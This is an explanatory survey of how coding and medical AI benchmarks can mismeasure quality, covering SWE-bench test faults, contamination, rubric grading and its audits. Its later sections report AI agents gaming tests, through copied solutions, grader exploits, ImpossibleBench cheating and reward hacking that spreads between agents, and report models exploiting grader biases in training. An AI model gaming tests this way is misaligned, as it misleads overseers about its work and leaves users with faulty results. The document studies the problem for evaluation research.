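*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where developers share code. Users describe bugs or request features in "issues", and developers respond with pull requests, which propose changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

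The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. The grader then runs two sets of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both with and without the developer's fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

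An issue counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

This was a sensible way to make "the issue is resolved" measurable because the tasks come from real users and the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's own report. A formal proof would need a formal specification, which an issue written in ordinary words doesn't provide.

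The weakness is that developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and knew what it looked like. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that a change from failing to passing shows only that the test can distinguish those two versions of the program. The test may still reject another patch that is correct or accept one that is wrong.

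### Screening out unfair tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but suspected that the scores understated the models' ability. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one of a function's settings had no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion. A model never sees that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

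To find such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was, and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If any of them gave a rating of 2 or 3, OpenAI dropped the problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems for these and other faults, leaving about 540. It selected 500 of those and called the new set SWE-bench Verified.

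The best score for OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

Both rating questions were about false rejects. A developer could add a comment if a test looked easy to game, but no rating covered whether a wrong patch could pass.

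### Tests that reject correct fixes

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

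They found that 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, but the task description never mentions that function. If an agent makes the diagrams correct but gives its function another name, the test file crashes before checking any diagrams.

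The example of a wide test comes from the mathematics library sympy. One pull request fixed three issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. The task description includes only the last issue, that the function misses a root equal to zero. Models often fixed this issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the full set because, as Wu and colleagues note, OpenAI picked problems its model tended to fail. The 362 problems it didn't pick may also include faulty ones, but o3 solved those 362 consistently, so their tests can't be impossible to pass.

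If all 82 tests were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best model was already close to that, which would explain why progress had slowed. But models were passing some of those 82 tests.

### How exposure in training helps

The original fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. OpenAI first noticed this contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible.

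One of them involved Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1, so it could use the name the tests required. An equally skilled programmer who had never seen the later version would have had to guess the name.

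Narrow tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. On a fair task, remembering the original fix saves a model some work, but it can succeed without it. On a task like the one from pylint, a model may need to remember the fix to pass. The score then partly measures what was in the training data, which is an example of the irrelevant easiness Messick described.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its ID number. The test shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

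Contamination and faulty tests need separate remedies. New or private tasks reduce contamination, but Wu and colleagues point out that a new task can still have weak tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had similar faults

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had tried to deal with both problems. They built a public set of 731 tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, and kept other tasks private. They also added a list of requirements to each description and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. In principle, these additions prevent failures like the one in pylint.

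*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit relied on analysis by Claude. In many of the tasks, the tests barely checked the feature. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so an agent could pass without making the requested change. In another task, the project's original code had treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The test had the same mistake, so it rejected correct code.

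OpenAI later ran its own audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then checked the flagged tasks in two ways:

- **Agents and a researcher.** AI agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which often settles what an ambiguous request means. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set.
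- **Engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

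This time the audit also had a category for tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents chose it for only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. Both figures are probably too low, because the engineers and agents looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter can find the error message left when a test wrongly fails a good patch, but it has nothing unusual to find when a test wrongly passes a bad one.

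Jeff Da, one of the benchmark's creators, then helped to repair it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They changed or removed far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken, partly because they also dealt with faults in the grading software, such as test runs that ran out of memory. When they changed a task's instructions, they asked an engineer who had never seen the task or the original fix to solve it from the new text alone. They kept the change only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false rejects, and it would have caught the missing function name in pylint.

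Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the remaining tasks. Unless it memorized the answers, almost none of these tasks can still have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But the score doesn't measure how many wrong solutions would pass. Dan and colleagues' engineers added almost no tests and discarded most of the tasks whose tests they found too weak.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) checks for tests that are too strict or too weak before using a task. Practising engineers wrote its 100 tasks, and nearly half come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly. These include valid alternatives to the reference solution, which overly strict tests would reject, and lazy or deliberately deceptive patches, which weak tests would accept. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, although Pigott had selected the tasks for difficulty.

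### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

A project might reject a patch that passes every test. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, who review and accept changes for their projects, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and said whether they would merge each one. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written the changes.

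Maintainers can be inconsistent or have different tastes, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from people and which from AI.

METR used the 68% as a baseline, so if the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the issues, METR counts this as 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with about 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

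The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- It didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

If the objective is "the bug is fixed", only the first two reasons indicate false accepts. A clumsy patch can still fix a bug, and SWE-bench's tests were not meant to measure style. The third reason matters if someone reads the score as the share of issues an agent can handle without help. Much of the gap therefore depends on which of these two claims the score is meant to support.

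The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise the change. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

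Other researchers have looked for wrong patches by running more tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared how patches that had passed behaved with how the original fixes behaved. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch them. In one Django task, the program has to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

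| Further check on patches that had passed | Result | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 68 of 877 failed (7.8%) | The patch broke something the project already tested |
| Comparison with the original fix | 260 of 877 behaved differently (29.6%) | The patch may be wrong, or just different |
| Strengthened tests by Yu and colleagues | 2,184 of 11,041 failed (19.8%) | The patch is wrong if the new tests are fair |
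| Review by maintainers | About half not merged, after adjustment | The patch is wrong, harmful or badly written |

The second row shows why a difference in behavior doesn't prove a patch is wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, the researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what should happen.

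Stronger tests can also reject correct patches, which is the problem the 2024 review tried to remove. Yu and colleagues report that their tests cut the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%. But Wu and colleagues note that before the main evaluation, the researchers found new tests tied to details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them. Any such tests they missed would make correct patches look wrong.

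### Why METR and OpenAI found such different rates of false rejects

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. This sample has little in common with the one OpenAI audited, so the result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the problems it audited were faulty.

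| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | How the sample was drawn | Faulty share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 issues that none of five leading systems had solved | 35% |
| OpenAI | 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts | 59.4% |
| METR | 27 issues with failed patches, from a pilot and a later check | 3.7% |

OpenAI looked for unfair tests where it was most likely to find them, among tasks that a strong model kept failing over 64 attempts. Bad luck and careless slips are unlikely to explain so many failures, so such a task is probably either hard or faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, chose their sample in a similar way and also found many faults. But they estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty, because leading systems could solve most of the tasks they hadn't inspected.

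METR started from individual failed patches, and a patch can fail for many ordinary reasons. If a weaker model writes a patch that doesn't work, the test correctly rejects it, even if the same test would also reject a correct patch. OpenAI would count that task as faulty, but METR's maintainers would see only a bad patch that failed.

The maintainers also required more than a working fix. If a patch fixed the bug but was too messy to merge, METR would count rejecting it as correct, while OpenAI would count that as a false reject. METR's three projects also don't include pylint or sympy, the sources of OpenAI's two examples.

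Finally, 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate. Even if METR had drawn them at random, which it says it didn't, finding one false reject would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. METR used the estimate to check whether ignoring false rejects had distorted its comparison, and correcting for a rate of 3.7% hardly changed the results. The estimate is enough for that purpose, but it isn't good evidence that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are fair.

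### Passing the tests without solving the task

Most of the wrong patches described so far that passed were honest attempts to fix the bug, but an agent can also try to pass the tests in ways that have nothing to do with fixing it. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied many of its solutions from GitHub. When they blocked the site, the model failed about a third of the tasks it had solved by copying. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, agents tried to exploit the grader or its surroundings in 13.8% of runs.

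It is usually hard to tell from a passing score whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. For instance, the task might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. Agents are instructed to follow the written task when the two conflict, so they can pass only by cheating, and the pass rate measures how often they do.

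The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, often cheated on tasks adapted from SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version. Clearer instructions reduced cheating, as did letting the agent stop and report a faulty test. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work.

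*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used tasks from ImpossibleBench to study agents that work in teams. Each task had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna.

When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece of work labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted.

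The label accounted for part of this effect. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Even a description of the rules made a difference. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code would be labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it.

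Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code in the record cheated too. They had still learned a method that passed the faulty test. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

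These rates don't apply to every model or to ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass.

The audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro found such tests in real benchmarks too. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would stop agents from earning the label by targeting the tests they can see. But the hidden tests have to be fair, because a test that rejects correct work may encourage other agents to cheat, as well as giving the honest ones too low a score. In another of the experiments, almost no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail.

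## Scoring medical answers with physicians' checklists

Medical advice has no test comparable to running a program to see whether a bug is gone. If a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, several answers may be equally good, and the child will probably recover whatever the chatbot writes. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, which grades such answers against physicians' checklists. Developers have since begun to train models on similar checklists, so there is now good evidence of what happens to a score when a model is trained on it.

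### From "a good medical answer" to 48,562 criteria

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, because good advice about a bumped head covers different things from advice about starting insulin.

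Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points to an answer that "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another deducts 8 points if the answer recommends doubling the next dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. A grader (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the original study) decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the sum by the total positive points available.

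The mix of criteria in effect defines a "good" answer. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public reimplementation, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and only 8% how well the answer communicates. Someone who thinks a frightened patient mainly needs a short, clear answer would have given communication more weight.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 0.32 and o3, a stronger model, scored 0.60, but physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 0.13. Physicians who could start from answers by April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). The physicians working without AI probably scored low because they wrote what they thought the patient needed, while the checklists gave points for everything their writers could think of, so the score doesn't show that physicians give bad advice.

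### How closely the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' using 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Macro-F1 is stricter than simple agreement. Physicians marked 77% of the cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

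Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 judgements. The agreement score was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 among physicians, so the model agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

That is good evidence for using the grader in place of a physician, but matching a physician isn't a high standard. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. Much of this disagreement averages out over thousands of conversations, but it could determine whether a single answer passes or fails.

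Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it.

The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing details, but most of it would remain, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

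The check also covers only those 34 shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Results can also change with the grader. When Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the grader on all 5,000 conversations, GPT-4o still scored 0.32, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.22. This narrowed the gap between the two models, which is harder to correct than a uniform shift.

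### The same judgements can give different scores

Even if everyone agrees about which criteria an answer meets, somebody still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a person with a cold asks about taking leftover antibiotics, and the checklist has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics don't treat viral infections | +7 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +5 | No |
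| Suggests rest and fluids | +3 | Yes |
| Advises keeping the antibiotics for the next illness | −6 | Yes |

HealthBench subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive points:

(7 + 3 − 6) ÷ (7 + 5 + 3) = 4 ÷ 15 = 27%

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a different rule. An answer earns points for each penalty it avoids, and the total includes the size of the penalties:

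(7 + 3 + 0) ÷ (7 + 5 + 3 + 6) = 10 ÷ 21 = 48%

A blank answer would score 6 ÷ 21, or 29%, under the second rule because it gives no bad advice, and zero under HealthBench's. An answer that met only the penalty criterion would score zero under the second rule and −40% under HealthBench's. HealthBench allows negative scores for single answers and limits only the overall average to between 0 and 1.

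For any one question, the two rules always put answers in the same order, since both depend on the points earned minus the penalties incurred. But they can rank two models differently across many questions. The second rule divides by a larger number when a checklist has heavy penalties, so those questions, which may well be the dangerous ones, have less influence on the average. (In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues all the weights were positive, so the choice of rule made no difference there.)

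A third rule gives no credit for low scores. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, an answer gets no points unless it meets at least 10 criteria. It earns 1 point for the tenth and 1 for each criterion after that, up to 21. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because physicians' answers met 10.19 criteria on average. They wanted to stop models from getting credit for scattered correct statements while missing essential safety checks. Eleven models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria, but under this rule the same judgements gave scores of 17.8% to 32.9%.

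The rule can favor an erratic model over a steady one that meets just as many criteria. Suppose one model meets 15 criteria in each of two cases, while another meets 27 in one and 3 in the other. Both have met half of the criteria, but the steady model scores 29% and the erratic one scores 43%, despite meeting very few criteria in one case. The score also doesn't depend on which 10 criteria an answer met, so a missing safety check may still go unnoticed.

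Reporting some criteria separately avoids part of this problem. In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues collected the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for questions from HealthBench. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, so their main weakness was leaving things out. But when the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. A patient would probably want to know that figure more than the total, and it can't be worked out from an average of the points.

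### Charging for length

Long answers have an advantage on a checklist because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI dealt with this in HealthBench Professional (2026), which tests how well models help clinicians rather than the general public. It has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, covering consultations, paperwork and research. Some tasks are designed to make the model fail.

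The scoring subtracts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000. A 4,000-character answer therefore loses

2,000 × 0.0000294 = 0.0588,

or 5.9 points out of 100. This discourages padding that earns nothing, but extra material can still be worth adding. On the checklist about antibiotics, listing the symptoms that need a doctor would add 5 ÷ 15, or 33 points. An answer could spend more than 11,000 extra characters on that list and still come out ahead.

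OpenAI reported scores of 43.7% for physicians' answers, 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians, its specialised product. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (May 2026) reported 62.7% in *MDIA* for a system that uses several Google models to research, write and check an answer. They treat the 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians as only suggestive, because the standard error of their own score is about 2.3 points and OpenAI published none for its product.

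Cruz and Rey-Blanco reached this score partly by adapting the answers to the formula. An earlier version of MDIA averaged 4,383 characters per answer and scored 61.7%. After examining how scores varied with length, they told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut padding but no medical content. The average length fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose by 1.1 points.

Under the formula, the deduction was about 7.0 points at the old average length and about 2.3 at the new one, so the shorter answers should have gained 4.7 points if they met the same criteria. They gained only 1.1. If the published scores include the full deduction, the answers must have lost roughly 3.6 points' worth of criteria despite the instruction to keep all the content. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the shorter answers a lower score, 65.9% instead of 67.7%, according to the paper's results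 table, though a footnote reports the change in the opposite direction.

Calling this cheating would be unfair, because OpenAI introduced the deduction to get shorter answers, and a busy clinician may well prefer an answer that is a third shorter, even if it omits a few points. But the team chose the length that suited the formula, and neither grader was a clinician who had to use the answers.

Changing how much of the conversation the model received had a much larger effect, though it didn't improve the system. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request for a table of the foods a diet allows. OpenAI's standard software passes on only the last message, which may not say which diet the user means. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco supplied the whole conversation, the score rose from 52.2% to 58.5%. That 6.3-point difference is larger than MDIA's lead, and they couldn't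 find out which method OpenAI had used for its own product.

### Why the best score overstates the best answer

Choosing whatever scores highest has a cost even when nobody tries to exploit the test. The simplest form of Goodhart's law needs only one assumption about the score:

score = quality + noise

An answer's score is the sum of its quality and noise, with all three measured here relative to their averages. If quality and noise are independent and follow the same normal distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other to a given score. For an answer that scores 2 above average, their expected values are therefore equal and add up to 2, so we should expect the answer's quality to be only 1 above average.

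If the variances differ, the general result for normal distributions is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the score has no consistent bias, its reliability is the fraction of an answer's difference from the average score that we should expect to reflect a real difference in quality. With a reliability of 0.8, an answer that scores 2 points above average should be 1.6 points better than average.

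This result is fairly reassuring because, in this model, expected quality never falls as the score rises. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, part of the apparent gain will not be real, but the chosen answer should still be better than a random one. The highest-scoring of 1,000 should be better still.

However, the derivation assumes that grading errors are random, so a model can't repeat a lucky score. A grader also makes consistent errors, and a system that gets many attempts can find them. For example, if the grader gives extra credit to answers that sound confident, a model can learn to sound confident every time. The error then depends on what the model writes, and pursuing a higher score can reduce quality.

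Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the missing term:

score = quality + bias + noise

They tested its effect by deliberately adding biases to the scoring used in reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In some runs, an answer also got a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. Ordinary training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

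The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with those answers. In the other two runs, the feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. A bias can therefore stay harmless for a long time and then become a problem later in training.

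### Training a model against a checklist

Real graders have biases that nobody planted, which makes those biases harder to measure. To measure them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the grader used in training with a stronger set of graders that had no influence on the training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions, each with its own checklist.

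The weak training grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same checklists. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong one on 92.1%. The panel isn't ground truth, but when Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts, the macro-F1 scores were about 0.80, similar to the agreement between human experts in earlier studies.

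Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the model gets credit for criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel members reject the same criteria, worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. This estimate is cautious because a criterion counts as rejected only when all three reject it.

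| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of what the model appeared to be learning was wrong, according to the whole panel.

The starting figure of 39% needs careful interpretation because it is much higher than the weak grader's ordinary error rate. On the untrained model's answers, only 10.3% of the weak grader's medical judgements gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused. But new credits are a selected group, and selection makes errors more common among them, as in the derivation above. The weak grader's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Random errors would not keep raising the total, so the error rate probably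 did not rise simply because the model ran out of real improvements, leaving mostly random errors among the new credits.

HealthBench, which uses physicians' checklists and a different grader, provided a separate check. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept its gains. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation when trained with the weak grader.

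### What the graders got wrong

Across all the runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had a model sort them into three kinds of error:

- **Accepting part of a requirement (36.0%).** If a criterion asks the answer to recommend stopping a drug and calling a doctor, the grader gives credit for only one of the two.
- **Reading in something unstated (34.6%).** The answer tells a patient to avoid ibuprofen, and the grader assumes that it has also explained why.
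- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** A criterion asks for a particular warning sign, and the grader accepts a general remark about watching for symptoms.

Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind of error. Clearer instructions alone may not, because the grader's prompt already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions in both. Those proportions also hardly changed during training, so the model apparently got better at exploiting the same errors instead of finding new ones. Someone checking a grader can therefore start with the same three patterns each time.

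### When the checklist itself is incomplete

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the checklist leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

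The graders were the same in both comparisons, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without checklists rated the trained model's answers as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The answers had become 2.8 times as long. They covered more but also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly.

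This imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list the facts that a good answer about insulin should mention, but not every false statement that a model might make about it. HealthBench has more criteria about false statements, which carry 22.5% of its weight, but it also mostly rewards inclusion.

The judges without checklists were instructed to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, so they were likely to mark down long answers. A patient might value the added detail more than these judges did, but a loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a difference in preference. The study doesn't prove that the balance of the criteria caused the decline, since the researchers didn't train another model on a more balanced set.

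### What the repairs achieved

Stronger graders had the clearest effect. In medicine they kept the exploitation rate at 15% to 21% and roughly halved the decline in overall quality compared with the weak grader. But the judges without checklists still preferred the untrained model, so better grading can't make up for what a checklist omits. Strong graders also cost more, so developers often use a cheap one for the many thousands of answers that training requires. In a later study, the stronger of two graders cost about 20 times as much as the weaker.

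That study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested a cheaper fix. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria on each checklist, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. The table shows scores from the stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions.

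| Model and test | No dropout, late in training | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late | No dropout, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it, improving late scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. In every row, the model trained without dropout scored higher at its peak than the models with dropout did late in training, so a developer who could recognise that peak would do better to stop training there.

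The training grader's score keeps rising, so it can't show when the stronger grader's score peaks. In the 8B medical run, the training grader's score reached 72%, while the stronger grader's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Periodically grading a sample with a stronger model would reveal the peak and take only modest extra compute.

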